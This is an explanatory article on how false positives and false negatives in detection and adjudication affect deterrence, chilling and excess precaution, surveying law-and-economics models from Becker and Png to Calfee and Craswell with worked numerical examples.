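# Over-deterrence when detection convicts the innocent

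## Penalties, detection and two kinds of mistake

Over-deterrence occurs when the prospect of a penalty leads people to give up acts that benefit society, or to spend more on precautions than they are worth. Errors in detection are one cause. For example, a breath test may read too high for a sober driver, or a bank's software may mistake an ordinary payment for fraud. If a severe penalty follows, people who never intended any harm have a reason to avoid anything that might look harmful. This loss of harmless or useful acts is called chilling.

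The problem can arise wherever someone imposes penalties on imperfect evidence. Courts and regulators do this, as do AI developers, who may deduct reward during training from outputs that a classifier has flagged. Most of the theory, though, comes from the economics of law enforcement. Jeremy Bentham worked out a good part of it in 1789, but economists then largely neglected the subject until Gary Becker's 1968 article, as *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) recounts.

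### What a fine should equal

A person considering a harmful act compares the gain from it with the expected sanction, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability of receiving it. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which makes an expected sanction of $100. A risk-neutral person, who values a gamble at its average outcome, would commit this offense for a gain of $101 but not for a gain of $99.

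Economists in this tradition count the offender's gain as part of social welfare, alongside the victim's loss, so they do not usually aim to stop every harmful act. On this view, society should tolerate an act that brings one person $5,000 and costs others $1,000. This is easier to accept for double parking than for violent crime. Stigler doubted that society places any positive value on a murderer's or an arsonist's gain. Excluding such gains would make higher sanctions and more enforcement desirable, though Polinsky and Shavell think that most of their conclusions would still hold.

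Given that aim, and a fixed probability of detection, the best fine equals the harm divided by the probability:

f = h / p

Suppose an act causes $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four. The fine should be $4,000, which makes the expected sanction $1,000, so people commit the act only if their gain exceeds the harm. With a fine of only $1,000, the expected sanction would be $250, and a person who stood to gain $300 would commit the act and cause $1,000 of harm. With a fine of $8,000, the expected sanction would be $2,000, and a person who stood to gain $1,500 would hold back, leaving society $500 worse off. The $8,000 fine over-deters even when the authorities make no mistakes about guilt.

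The formula has a practical limit, since nobody can pay more than they own. If the offender in the example has $3,000, the expected sanction cannot exceed $750 unless the authorities catch a larger share of offenders or use prison.

### Becker's argument for the highest possible fine

The formula takes the probability of detection as given. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated that probability as something society buys by paying for police, judges and juries. The question then becomes which combination of fine and detection achieves deterrence at the lowest cost.

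A fine moves money from the offender to the public, so society as a whole loses only the expense of collecting it. Prison, by contrast, requires guards and buildings and takes up the prisoner's working time, and detection also uses up resources. A risk-neutral offender responds only to the expected sanction, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of detection, so a likely small fine and an unlikely large one deter equally if that product is the same.

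If the $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection rises to $10,000 and the chance of detection falls to 10%, the expected sanction is still $1,000. The same people offend and do the same harm, but the police budget is smaller. A $50,000 fine with a 2% chance of detection also has an expected sanction of $1,000, and policing costs even less. Each further step of this kind saves money until the fine equals everything the offender owns.

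Becker himself wrote of lowering the probability of detection arbitrarily close to zero and raising the fine to match, without setting a maximum fine. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that two works of 1979, one of them their own, concluded that the fine should be as high as feasible. They also show that once the fine is at its maximum, society should set the probability of detection so that the expected sanction is slightly less than the harm. The people who start offending as a result gain almost as much as the harm they cause, so the net loss from their acts is small, while society saves money on police.

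Becker also doubted whether the argument fits real offenders. Judges commonly believed that certainty of punishment deters more than severity does, and the crime statistics available at the time seemed to support this. In Becker's framework, people who respond this way must like risk. A small chance of a huge fine deters them less than a good chance of a moderate one, so cutting detection and raising penalties produces more crime. Becker added that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

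Becker qualifies Bentham's rule that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be." The rule is correct if the probability of detection is fixed and society can change only the fine. If society chooses both, the two often rise and fall together. For a more damaging offense, for instance, society should increase both the fine and the policing. Much of the disagreement about mistaken penalties arises because some writers hold detection fixed and others do not.

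No country combines huge fines with minimal enforcement, as the argument implies it should. When Polinsky and Shavell wrote, most American parking fines were under $50, and the tax authorities had audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995, with a usual penalty of 20% of the underpayment. They took this as a sign that governments could save money by raising fines and cutting enforcement. Other economists suspected that the theory was incomplete. Stigler observed that if a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, the thief may as well steal $5,000, so lesser crimes need lesser penalties. Police patrols also watch for many offenses at once. Patrols frequent enough to catch dangerous drivers will also catch many people dropping litter, so littering doesn't need a ruinous fine. Finally, most people dislike risk. For them, a 2% chance of losing everything they own is worse than losing 2%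 of it for certain, so a huge fine is no longer a harmless transfer of money.

All of these objections would hold even if courts never made mistakes. Becker's argument in its basic form also assumes that only people who have done harm pay, in which case a severe fine can have almost no side effects. Consider a law that fines a firm only if it neglected a reasonable precaution (lawyers call this fault-based liability; under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays). The precaution costs $700 and prevents $1,000 of harm. With a 25% chance of detection, a $4,000 fine is enough to make the firm comply. A $40,000 fine would do the same, and the firm would pay neither, because a firm that takes the precaution isn't liable. Polinsky and Shavell, who give the $4,000 version of this example, add that it no longer holds when the legal process makes mistakes.

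### False positives and false negatives

Suppose that police stop drivers at random and test their blood for alcohol, an example Polinsky and Shavell use. If the test overstates a sober driver's blood alcohol and the driver receives a fine, that is a false positive, meaning a penalty or flag that falls on someone who did nothing harmful. If it understates a drunk driver's blood alcohol and the driver goes free, that is a false negative. A drunk driver whom the police never stop also goes free, but this is incomplete detection rather than a false negative, which requires the authorities to check someone and get the wrong result.

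Many papers call the two errors type I and type II, but they don't all assign the labels the same way, so a finding about "type I errors" can mean opposite things in two papers on the same subject. In statistics, a type I error means rejecting a starting hypothesis that is true (Lancaster University, *Decision errors*). If a court starts from the hypothesis of innocence, convicting an innocent person is the type I error, and Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) use the labels in this sense. Some economists reverse them. In *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime* (2014), a study of how to set penalties for acts that the authorities observe imperfectly, Chakraborty and McAfee call an error in the defendant's favor type I and an error in the plaintiff's favor type II. Polinsky and Shavell did the same in 1998, but by 2005 they had replaced the numbers with "mistaken acquittal" and "mistaken conviction."

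With a given body of evidence, reducing one error means accepting more of the other. Whoever imposes the sanction must choose an evidence threshold, the strength of evidence above which the sanction applies. A higher threshold spares more innocent people and lets more guilty ones go. Stigler described the extreme case, in which an agency could easily catch most of the guilty because nobody limited how many innocent people it charged and convicted. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow examines where to set the threshold in his work on the burden of proof. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but investigators and laboratories cost money.

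### Why most flagged people can be innocent

A detector with a low rate of false positives can still flag mostly innocent people when the base rate, the share of harmful acts among all acts examined, is low. Suppose a detector flags 90% of harmful acts and only 1% of benign ones, and it examines 100,000 acts, of which 200 are harmful.

| | Harmful acts | Benign acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 998 | 1,178 |
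| Not flagged | 20 | 98,802 | 98,822 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The detector flags only one benign act in a hundred, but there are so many benign acts that they make up about 85% of the acts it flags. If 20,000 of the 100,000 acts had been harmful, the same detector would have flagged 18,000 harmful acts and 800 benign ones, and only about 4% of the flags would have been mistaken.

In general, let b be the base rate, a the chance that the detector flags a benign act, and d the chance that it flags a harmful one. The share of flagged acts that are benign is

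a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + db]

When b is very small, a flagged act is likely to be harmful only if a is very small too. In the example, most flagged acts would be harmful only if the false-positive rate fell from 1% to below 0.18%.

The trade-off between missing the guilty and accusing the innocent has mattered in security screening. The US Department of Energy asked the National Research Council to assess polygraph (lie detector) tests for staff at the department's laboratories. *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the National Academies' summary of the findings, explains that because spies make up a tiny fraction of the employees tested, a test sensitive enough to catch most of them will also mark large numbers of honest employees as liars. A test that wrongly accuses few people, such as those several agencies were using, will miss most serious violators and still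 accuse some truthful people.

In the example, an official deciding what a flag proves needs the 85%. A person deciding how to behave cares more about the 1%, the chance that a lawful act will lead to a sanction. With a $10,000 fine, each lawful act carries an expected cost of $100. An offender can expect to pay $9,000, but lawful acts are so much more common that innocent people would pay nearly $10 million in fines, compared with $1.8 million for guilty people.

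### Three decisions that a mistaken sanction can distort

The most obvious decision these mistakes affect is whether to commit the harmful act. False negatives encourage offending by lowering the expected penalty. False positives also encourage it, though less obviously, because people who may be punished even when they obey the law have less to gain by obeying it. Stigler made this point in a sentence, and the economist Ivan Png built it into a formal model in 1986.

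People also decide whether to take part in an activity and how much of it to do, which economists call the activity level. A driver chooses whether to drive drunk, but also how many miles to drive, and a sober driver who fears a faulty test can avoid the risk by staying at home. The National Academies warned that some government scientists and other skilled staff might similarly leave for fear that a polygraph would brand them dishonest, in which case the sanction would discourage useful work. False negatives have the opposite effect, because they let people escape some of the penalties for a risky activity. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the two errors together could therefore leave society with too much of the activity or too little.

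The remaining decision is how much care to take. Suppose a court fines firms for carelessness but cannot measure their care exactly. A firm that has already taken every sensible precaution still has a 5% chance of a mistaken $10,000 fine, and it can cut that chance to 1% by spending another $300. This lowers its expected fines by $400, so the firm gains $100 on average, even if the spending prevents no harm. Richard Craswell and John Calfee drew attention to this motive for excessive precaution, also in 1986.

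A larger fine does not affect these decisions in the same way. It can restore some of the deterrence lost to mistakes, but it also gives innocent people a stronger reason to quit the activity or overspend on precautions. Polinsky and Shavell find that whether mistakes call for a lower fine depends on the assumptions. If the probability of detection is fixed, the fine should rise to make up for the lost deterrence. If society can also choose the probability, and people are risk neutral, the fine stays at its maximum with or without mistakes. If people dislike risk, the fine may have to fall, possibly by a great deal, because the law-abiding people who risk a mistaken fine often far outnumber the offenders.

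## Theory: why mistakes weaken deterrence and drive people out of lawful activity

When innocent people sometimes pay fines too, deterrence depends on the difference between an offender's expected fine and an innocent person's.

### How each kind of mistake narrows the gap

Polinsky and Shavell express this gap as a formula. Let p be the probability that the authorities examine a person, f the fine, and g the person's gain from a harmful act. The false-negative rate, eA, is the chance that an offender goes free after being examined. The false-positive rate, eC, is the chance that an innocent person has to pay after being examined. (A and C stand for acquittal and conviction.) An offender expects to pay p(1 − eA)f, while someone who holds back expects to pay p × eC × f. A risk-neutral person therefore offends only if

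g − p(1 − eA)f > −p × eC × f

which rearranges to

g > (1 − eA − eC)pf

Suppose the authorities examine everyone and the fine is 100. If they miss 20% of offenders and never fine the innocent, offending costs 80 on average and obeying costs nothing, so the fine deters anyone who would gain less than 80. If they also fine 10% of innocent people, obeying costs 10 on average, so offending costs only 70 more than obeying. People who would gain between 70 and 80 then start to offend, even though the average fine for offenders is still 80.

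The two error rates enter the formula in the same way, so one extra percentage point on either lowers the threshold by 1% of pf. In this sense, the two mistakes weaken deterrence equally. In *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) write that one more wrongful conviction changes as many people's behavior as one more wrongful acquittal. That is true only if offenders and innocent people are equally numerous. In the earlier base-rate example, 200 of the 100,000 acts were harmful, so an extra percentage point of false positives adds 998 mistaken sanctions, while an extra point of false negatives lets two more offenders go free. Both changes weaken deterrence by the same amount, so when offenders are rare, each one who goes free does far more damage than each mistaken sanction.

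The claim that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence equally also assumes that people are risk neutral. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, argue that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more if people dislike risk or losses, a prediction they tested in the laboratory.

If the probability of examination is fixed, the authorities can restore deterrence by raising the fine until the threshold equals the harm, h:

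f = h / [p(1 − eA − eC)]

With a harm of 100 and everyone examined, the formula gives these fines:

| False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Fine needed | Expected fine for an innocent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 142.9 | 14.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 500 | 200 |

The innocent person's burden grows faster than the false-positive rate because the fine rises with that rate. When the rate goes from 0.1 to 0.3, the burden more than quadruples. If the two error rates add up to 1, guilty and innocent people pay equally often, so no fine can deter.

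Under Becker's argument the fine is already as high as it can go, so the authorities can respond to mistakes only by examining more people or fewer. Polinsky and Shavell find that either could be right, because mistakes increase the detection needed for a given level of deterrence but also reduce the deterrence that each dollar spent on detection buys.

### Png's fine and subsidy

The higher fine restores the incentive to take care but discourages people from taking part in the activity at all. Png's 1986 article, *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error*, addresses both effects. One of its examples, as Lando recounts in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (2004), is motorcycling, where people decide whether to ride and, if they do, whether to take care. If courts misjudge riders' care, riders have less reason to be careful, and the risk of a mistaken judgment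 also acts as a tax on riding. Png's remedy, in Polinsky and Shavell's summary, is to raise the penalty and subsidize participation.

The figures in the table's third row illustrate this. Suppose a careless rider does 100 of harm and a careful one does none. Inspectors check every rider, miss 20% of the careless ones and wrongly fine 10% of the careful ones. The fine is 142.9, so careful riders expect to pay 14.3. Someone who would get 10 of enjoyment from careful riding stays at home, and society loses that 10 without preventing any harm. Careless riders expect to pay 114.3, which is more than the harm they do. Someone who would gain 105 from careless riding, and nothing from careful riding, also stays at home. By the usual economic accounting, which counts the offender's gain, society loses 5.

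A subsidy of 14.3 for every rider corrects both errors. On average, careful riders now pay nothing and careless riders pay 100. The subsidy doesn't weaken the incentive to take care, because riders receive it whether or not they are careful.

The scheme also pays for itself. If 50 of 1,000 riders are careless, the inspectors fine 95 careful riders and 40 careless ones and collect about 19,286. The subsidies cost about 14,286. The remaining 5,000 equals the harm done by the 50 careless riders.

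A fine can't achieve this on its own because it affects both whether people ride and how carefully they ride. If the authorities cut the fine to 100 and pay no subsidy, careful riders expect to pay only 10, so fewer of them give up riding. But careless riders then expect to pay only 70 more than careful ones, so riders will be careless if it saves them more than 70.

The subsidy of 14.3 is right only if careful riding is harmless. Most risky activities do some harm even when people are careful, and Polinsky and Shavell show that people choose the right amount of an activity only if they pay for that remaining harm as well as for their precautions. A fault-based rule doesn't make careful people pay for the harm they still cause. A driver whose car meets the emissions standard pollutes with every mile but pays nothing for it, so he drives too much.

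Mistaken fines push careful people in the right direction when they would otherwise do too much of something. If each careful rider does 5 of harm, the right subsidy falls to 9.3, so careful riders pay 5 on average and careless riders pay 105. If each careful rider does 14.3 of harm, no subsidy is needed. If each does 30, riders should pay a tax of 15.7 on top of the fines. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that people generally take part too much under a fault-based rule, and that only a sufficiently high chance of mistaken conviction would reverse this. Showing over-deterrence therefore requires knowing how much harm the activity does when people are careful, not only that false positives drive people out of it.

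The authorities must also know who is taking part in the lawful activity. They could subsidize licensed motorcyclists, but it is harder to see how they would subsidize everyone who walks past a shop and might be mistaken for a thief.

### Working back from the error rates

Chakraborty and McAfee study a more general problem than Png, whose model has one type of injurer. They let people differ in how much they gain from each action. Their leading example is a speeding driver whose speed the police measure imperfectly. They ask whether one schedule of payments, based only on the measurement, can make every person's average payment for each action equal the harm it does to others.

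The method is to write down how often each action produces each reading and then solve for the payments. In the motorcycle example there are two actions and two readings. Let F be what a flagged rider pays and U what an unflagged rider pays. Careful riders should pay nothing on average and careless riders should pay 100:

0.1F + 0.9U = 0

0.8F + 0.2U = 100

The solution is F = 128.6 and U = −14.3, so flagged riders pay 128.6 and unflagged riders receive 14.3. This matches Png's scheme, in which a flagged rider pays a fine of 142.9 and collects a subsidy of 14.3, for a net payment of 128.6. In matrix notation the equations are Ap = s, where A is the table of probabilities, p the list of payments and s the list of harms. When A has an inverse, the payments are p = A⁻¹s.

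The method fails if careful and careless riders are equally likely to be flagged, for the same reason that no fine could deter in that case. It can also fail when there are more kinds of action than kinds of reading. Suppose some riders are mildly careless. They do 60 of harm each, and the inspectors flag 30% of them. The other two actions have already fixed the payments, under which a mildly careless rider pays only 28.6 on average. No other schedule would help, because the inspectors would also flag 30% of a group in which two riders in seven are careless and the rest are careful. That group's average harm is 28.6. Flags alone can't distinguish the two groups, so no payment based on flags can average 28.6 per rider in one and 60 in the other.

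Chakraborty and McAfee prove that this is the only obstacle when the numbers of actions and readings are finite. A schedule exists if and only if any two mixtures of behavior that differ in average harm also differ in the readings they produce. If actions and readings vary continuously, as speeds do, the same condition guarantees a schedule that comes as close as one likes to the right charges but may never match them exactly. The inspectors in the example could meet the condition by adding a third reading, such as "borderline," if it came up often enough among mildly careless riders to distinguish them from the mixed group.

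Mistakes do not always push the penalty up. With a graded measurement, Chakraborty and McAfee find that small errors can call for a penalty below the harm. For an instrument that is right on average, the approximate penalty is

p(x) ≈ s(x) − ½σ²(x)s″(x)

where s(x) is the harm at speed x, σ²(x) is the variance of the measurement error, and s″(x) shows how sharply the harm curve bends upward. Suppose the harm in dollars is the square of the speed divided by 100, so that driving at 60 mph does $36 of harm. A radar gun with a standard deviation of 10 mph reads too high as often as too low, but the high readings add more to the fine than the low readings take off. If the police charge the harm that matches each reading, a driver at 60 mph pays $37 on average. The right schedule takes $1 off every fine. If harm rose less and less steeply with speed, the correction would go the other way and the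 fine would exceed the harm.

A schedule that works on average can still be very hard on individuals. If both error rates were 0.45, flagged riders would have to pay 550 and unflagged riders would receive 450, to control an act that does 100 of harm. Chakraborty and McAfee accept that courts may be hostile to such extreme payments, and that people facing large penalties will contest them, with successful appeals invalidating the calculation. They think errors are usually small where penalties are used, because courts tend to exclude unreliable evidence. The schedule is also best for society only if people are risk-neutral, since risk-averse people would suffer from the gamble itself.

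### Punishing the wrong person

The discussion so far has assumed that innocent people face a risk that offenders do not. The legal scholar Richard Posner expressed the usual view that accuracy "increases the returns to being innocent." Lando replied in a 2006 article that this is true of only some mistakes.

Consider someone who is thinking of robbing a bank. If they don't rob it, there is no robbery to investigate, so no court can wrongly convict them of it. A court might still convict them of a robbery that somebody else committed, but robbing this bank wouldn't remove that risk. Lando calls this a mistake about identity. A radar gun that reads too high for a lawful driver produces a mistake about the act. In identity cases the guilty and the innocent both bear the risk of a mistaken sanction, so it cancels out when a person compares the two options. The condition for offending becomes

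g > (1 − eA)s

where s is the sanction, and the false-positive rate drops out.

Garoupa and Rizzolli illustrate the disagreement between Png and Lando with a numerical example. A criminal has a 50% chance of a $50 fine, so the expected fine is $25. In Png's case, only innocent people face an additional 10% chance of the same fine. Their expected fine is $5, so committing a crime raises it by only $20. If criminals also face the additional 10% risk, their expected fine rises to $30 and the difference returns to $25, as Lando claims.

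Garoupa and Rizzolli object that whenever a court convicts the wrong person of a crime, the person who committed it goes free. Mistakes about identity therefore also produce false negatives. If the criminal's chance of conviction for their own crime falls from 50% to 40%, the difference drops to $20 again. Their model sets the number of wrongful acquittals equal to the number of convictions for other people's crimes, and they find that the crime rate rises with mistakes about identity. Lando's result holds only if mistakes about the act fall at a particular rate as mistakes about identity rise, and Garoupa and Rizzolli see no reason to expect that.

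They also note that Lando's result holds only if courts can punish a criminal twice, once for their own crime and once for someone else's. If someone convicted of their own crime can't also be convicted of another person's, the criminal in the example expects to pay $27.50, which is $22.50 more than the innocent person's $5.

Much of this dispute depends on what would have happened without the mistake. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 100 robbers commit one robbery each, and the courts convict the wrong person for ten of the robberies. Every adult, robber or not, runs a risk of about one in 1,000 of conviction for someone else's robbery. Because that risk is the same either way, it doesn't affect the decision to rob. If the police would otherwise have caught all ten robbers who stay free, the mistakes lower a robber's chance of conviction by ten percentage points. If the police would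 have caught none of them, the mistakes make no difference to deterrence.

Lando had anticipated this effect and thought it small. If one offense in ten led to the conviction of the wrong person, and the police would otherwise have found the real offender in 30% of those cases, a criminal's chance of punishment would fall by three percentage points. Lando considered one in ten very high for most serious crimes. *How does the probability of wrongful conviction affect the standard of proof?* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2017) cites an estimate that between 3.3% and 5% of convictions for capital rape-murder are wrongful. At 5%, Lando's method gives a fall of at most 1.5 points. Lando also argued that the police may drop a case after an acquittal as readily as after a wrongful conviction, and that officers who close one case move on to others. An offender who frames someone else is an exception, because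 the wrongful conviction is part of the plan.

Garoupa and Rizzolli correctly link the two errors in identity cases, but their model links them too tightly, because many criminals escape without anyone else being blamed. Obidzinski and Oytana allow for this in their model. They agree with Lando that, for a given rate of wrongful acquittal, identity mistakes do not change the gain at which a person decides to offend. They add that every crime creates a risk that an innocent person will be punished for it, a harm the offender ignores. Society therefore has more reason to prevent crimes when identity mistakes are possible, and existing deterrence falls further short of what it should be.

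Other indirect effects may weaken or strengthen deterrence. A known mugger may reason that if they leave a victim alone, someone else will commit the crime and the police will suspect them anyway. Lando puts their resulting risk of wrongful conviction at half a percent, assuming ten possible suspects, a 50% chance that another person commits the mugging and a 10% chance that a court convicts the wrong suspect. However, a criminal record makes a future wrongful conviction more likely, which gives people another reason to avoid getting one. Garoupa and Rizzolli note that the economist Isaac Ehrlich suggested convicting an innocent person may increase deterrence if the public believes the verdict.

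In *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, Mungan (2017) reports that economists have reached no consensus on the question, and looks at reputation. A criminal record means less when many people who have one are innocent. This applies to both kinds of mistake, and it would weaken any deterrence that comes from fear of disgrace.

### When the law-abiding rarely face a judgment

The formula with both error rates assumes that the authorities are as likely to examine an innocent person as an offender. Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, argue that this is often untrue even when the mistake concerns the act. Many sanctions apply only after harm has occurred, and lawful behavior causes harm less often, so people who obey the law are less likely to come before a court that could misjudge them.

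To allow for this, let pH be the chance that a harmful act leads to a judgment and pL the chance that a lawful act does. A person then offends only if

g > [pH(1 − eA) − pL × eC]f

Suppose careless driving leads to an accident and a trial 10% of the time and careful driving 1% of the time, and courts still wrongly acquit 20% of the careless drivers they try and wrongly convict 10% of the careful ones. The threshold is then 7.9% of the fine. It would rise to only 8% if courts stopped convicting careful drivers, but to 9.9% if they stopped acquitting careless ones. In this case false positives weaken deterrence only slightly, and the fine hardly needs to rise to make up for them.

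Equal dilution better describes random breath tests, speed cameras and routine screening, where the authorities check people whether or not anything has gone wrong. The false-positive rate then applies to every lawful act they check.

Lando and Mungan accept that false positives can chill useful activities, but they don't think this happens generally. They add that the resulting fall in activity, or rise in deterrence, is sometimes desirable. They also argue that chilling can't explain why criminal courts demand strong evidence, because courts demand it for every kind of crime. Their doubts are most persuasive for mistakes about identity. A motorcyclist can avoid a faulty inspection by giving up riding, but an ordinary person has no particular activity to give up to avoid being mistaken for a stranger's murderer.

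For mistakes about the act, the result also depends on how many options people have. Lando gives the example of a robber choosing between a toy gun and a real one. If a court may mistake the toy for a real gun, the robber gains less by choosing the toy, as Png's argument implies. But the robber could also carry no gun, and the same risk makes that option more attractive.

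## Theory: excessive care when the standard is uncertain

In many regulated activities, people have more than the two or three options in Png's and Lando's examples. A driver can drive at any speed, and a factory can release any amount of waste. Mistakes weaken the incentive to obey when people can only obey or disobey, but they can make people too careful when any level of care is possible, because extra care protects them from a mistaken judgment.

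Calfee and Craswell set out the standard model of this effect in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. They published a version the next year as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. They call the result over-compliance, meaning more care than is best for society.

### Two opposing forces

Let x be the amount a factory pollutes. More pollution brings the factory a benefit B(x), such as lower costs, and does harm L(x) to other people. At the best level for society, x*, one more unit of pollution is worth exactly as much to the factory as it costs everyone else:

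B′(x*) = L′(x*)

The prime marks a rate of change, so L′ is the harm that one more unit adds.

The factory is liable if x exceeds a legal limit, but the law may require only "reasonable care," and the factory cannot know in advance where a court will put the limit. F(x) is the chance that the limit is below x, and therefore the chance that a factory polluting at level x will be liable. It rises with x at the rate F′.

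Suppose a liable factory must pay for all the harm it has done, a rule called full damages. Its expected payoff is

B(x) − F(x)L(x)

One more unit of pollution changes this payoff by B′ − FL′ − F′L. At the best level B′ equals L′, so the change is

(1 − F)L′ − F′L

If this is positive, the factory gains by polluting more than the best level. If it is negative, the factory gains by polluting less.

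The first term, (1 − F)L′, reflects the loss of deterrence when offenders may escape. The factory expects to pay for only part of the harm it adds, so it takes too little care. The second term, F′L, has the opposite effect. By polluting less, the factory also improves its chance of paying nothing. This greatly benefits the factory but not society, because the victims bear whatever harm the factory doesn't pay for.

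Suppose that at the best level of pollution the harm is 100 (in thousands of dollars) and one more ton would add 10. The factory has a 50% chance of being liable, and each extra ton adds ten percentage points to that chance. The push towards too little care is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the push towards too much is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the factory over-complies. If it cuts a tenth of a ton, the harm falls from 100 to 99 and the chance of liability from 50% to 49%, so expected damages fall from 50 to about 48.5. The factory would spend up to about 1.5 on this cut, which is worth only 1 to society.

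A factory at the best level should not be liable, but courts hold this one liable half the time. The mistake resembles a false positive, except that the factory has done some harm.

Which force is stronger depends largely on how much the chance of liability changes with behavior. If each ton added only five percentage points to that chance, the two forces would cancel. At two points per ton, the factory would pollute too much. The response is weak when courts disagree widely about what is reasonable, because a small improvement then sways few of them. In *Legal Error*, a survey of this literature, Schwartz (1998) concludes that people generally take too much care unless the views of judges and juries vary a great deal.

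Calfee and Craswell show that courts' errors don't cancel out even if courts set the limit on risk too high as often as too low. Suppose an accident costs $1 million, the best level of risk is 2% a year, and the courts' limits are spread evenly between 1% and 3%. A firm at 2% has a 50% chance of being liable for any accident, so it expects to pay $10,000 a year. At 1.5%, its chance of being liable falls to 25% and its expected payment to $3,750. The firm saves $6,250 in expected payments by preventing $5,000 of expected harm.

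### When extra care lowers the chance of liability

The second force disappears if F′ is zero, meaning that safer behavior doesn't change the chance of liability. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) explains when this is likely. For example, whether a police officer is on the road doesn't depend on how fast anyone drives. Under strict liability, a court may make mistakes about who caused the harm, but these need not depend on how careful the defendant was.

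In most other cases, the chance of being punished or held liable does depend on how the person behaved. An officer who sees two speeding drivers is more likely to stop the one going 30 mph over the limit than the one going 5 mph over. Prosecutors with small budgets pursue the worst offenders, and victims are more likely to sue when they have lost more. When courts have to decide whether defendants behaved reasonably, those who behaved better are more likely to win.

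Craswell illustrates the difference with a firm that has a 1% risk of leaking toxic waste. A precaution would cut the damage from a leak from $6 million to $5 million, so it is worth $10,000 to society. If the firm has a 25% chance of being liable for a leak whatever it does, the precaution saves it only $2,500. If the precaution also cuts the chance of liability to 10%, the firm's expected payment falls from $15,000 to $5,000, and the $10,000 saving gives it the right incentive. If the chance falls to 5% instead, the firm saves $12,500 and will spend too much.

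Earlier economists generally missed this incentive. As Calfee and Craswell point out, they assumed that the probability of punishment depended on police budgets, or they modeled people as having only two choices. Png's motorcyclists, for example, can be careful or careless, but a careful rider can't take more care to reduce a 10% risk of a mistaken fine. Schwartz thinks this is why the two kinds of model reach opposite conclusions.

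Both can be right because they concern different mistakes. If a breath test misreads sober drivers at random, a driver who has had nothing to drink can't do anything more to pass it. If the test is more likely to misread someone who has had one glass of wine, drivers who could safely have drunk that glass will skip it.

### Full and incremental damages

Over-compliance also depends on what a liable person must pay. Under incremental damages, a liable person pays only for the harm that meeting the standard would have prevented. The legal scholars Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan argued that uncertainty never causes excessive care under this rule.

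Schwartz recounts Kahan's example of a fence around a cricket ground. A ten-foot fence is best for society, but the court mistakenly requires eleven feet. Suppose the extra foot would cost $500 and prevent $400 of damage, while balls that fly higher than eleven feet do another $2,000 of damage. Under incremental damages, the owner of a ten-foot fence pays only for the $400 of damage that the extra foot would have prevented, so the owner leaves the fence at ten feet. Under full damages, the owner would pay $2,400, so the owner builds the extra foot, spending $500 to prevent $400 of damage.

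In the model, a factory that pollutes at x when the limit is z pays L(x) − L(z). If it has only just exceeded the limit, it pays almost nothing, so it has little to gain by moving to the safe side. One more unit of pollution raises its expected payment by FL′, without the F′L that full damages add. The balance at the best level is

(1 − F)L′

This can't be negative, so the factory never over-complies. It pollutes too much unless it is certain to be liable. The usual rule of dividing harm by probability works here, because multiplying the incremental damages by 1/F corrects the excess pollution.

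Courts don't always use incremental damages. They can easily tell whether a ball would have cleared a higher fence, but have much more trouble telling whether a speeding driver would have hit the same pedestrian at a lower speed. Schwartz suggests that courts may award incremental damages when the question is easy and full damages when it isn't, though he finds no clear evidence of how often they do either. Craswell adds that courts usually don't reduce damages for the statistical chance that a similar accident would have happened anyway.

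Even when incremental damages prevent over-compliance, uncertainty can still give firms a reason to leave a useful activity. Baker and Raskolnikov show in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that vaguer rules make even risk-neutral firms worse off when sanctions rise with the size of the violation. A firm pays more if the limit turns out to be stricter than expected, but a firm already within the limit saves nothing if it turns out to be laxer.

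### The corrected penalties

All of these penalties fit one formula. Let J be the sanction for barely exceeding the limit, and S the rate at which the sanction then rises with x. One more unit of pollution raises the expected sanction by

F′J + FS

The factory chooses the best level if this equals L′, the harm that the extra unit does. The formula gives the right size for each kind of penalty that Calfee and Craswell consider:

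- If the court multiplies full damages by M, then J = ML and S = ML′. The right multiplier is M = L′ / (FL′ + F′L).
- If everyone who is liable pays the same fine K, then J = K and S = 0. The right fine is K = L′ / F′.
- If the penalty starts at D and then rises in step with the harm, then J = D and S = L′. The right starting penalty is D = (1 − F)L′ / F′.

In the factory example, the expected sanction should rise by 10 for each extra ton:

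| Penalty | Rise in expected sanction per extra ton | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full damages | 0.1 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 | Too much care |
| Full damages times 2 (the usual rule) | 30 | Far too much care |
| Full damages times 2/3 | 10 | Best level |
| Constant fine of 200 (the usual rule) | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | Too much care |
| Constant fine of 100 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | Best level |
| Incremental damages | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Too little care |
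| Incremental damages times 2 | 10 | Best level |
| Penalty starting at 50 | 0.1 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 | Best level |

Under the usual rule, a 50% chance of liability calls for double damages. In this example, the right multiplier is only two-thirds, so damages should be less than the harm the factory does. The right multiplier is below 1 whenever full damages would cause over-compliance. It equals the usual 1/F only when extra care doesn't change the chance of liability (F′ = 0), and it is lower whenever extra care reduces that chance.

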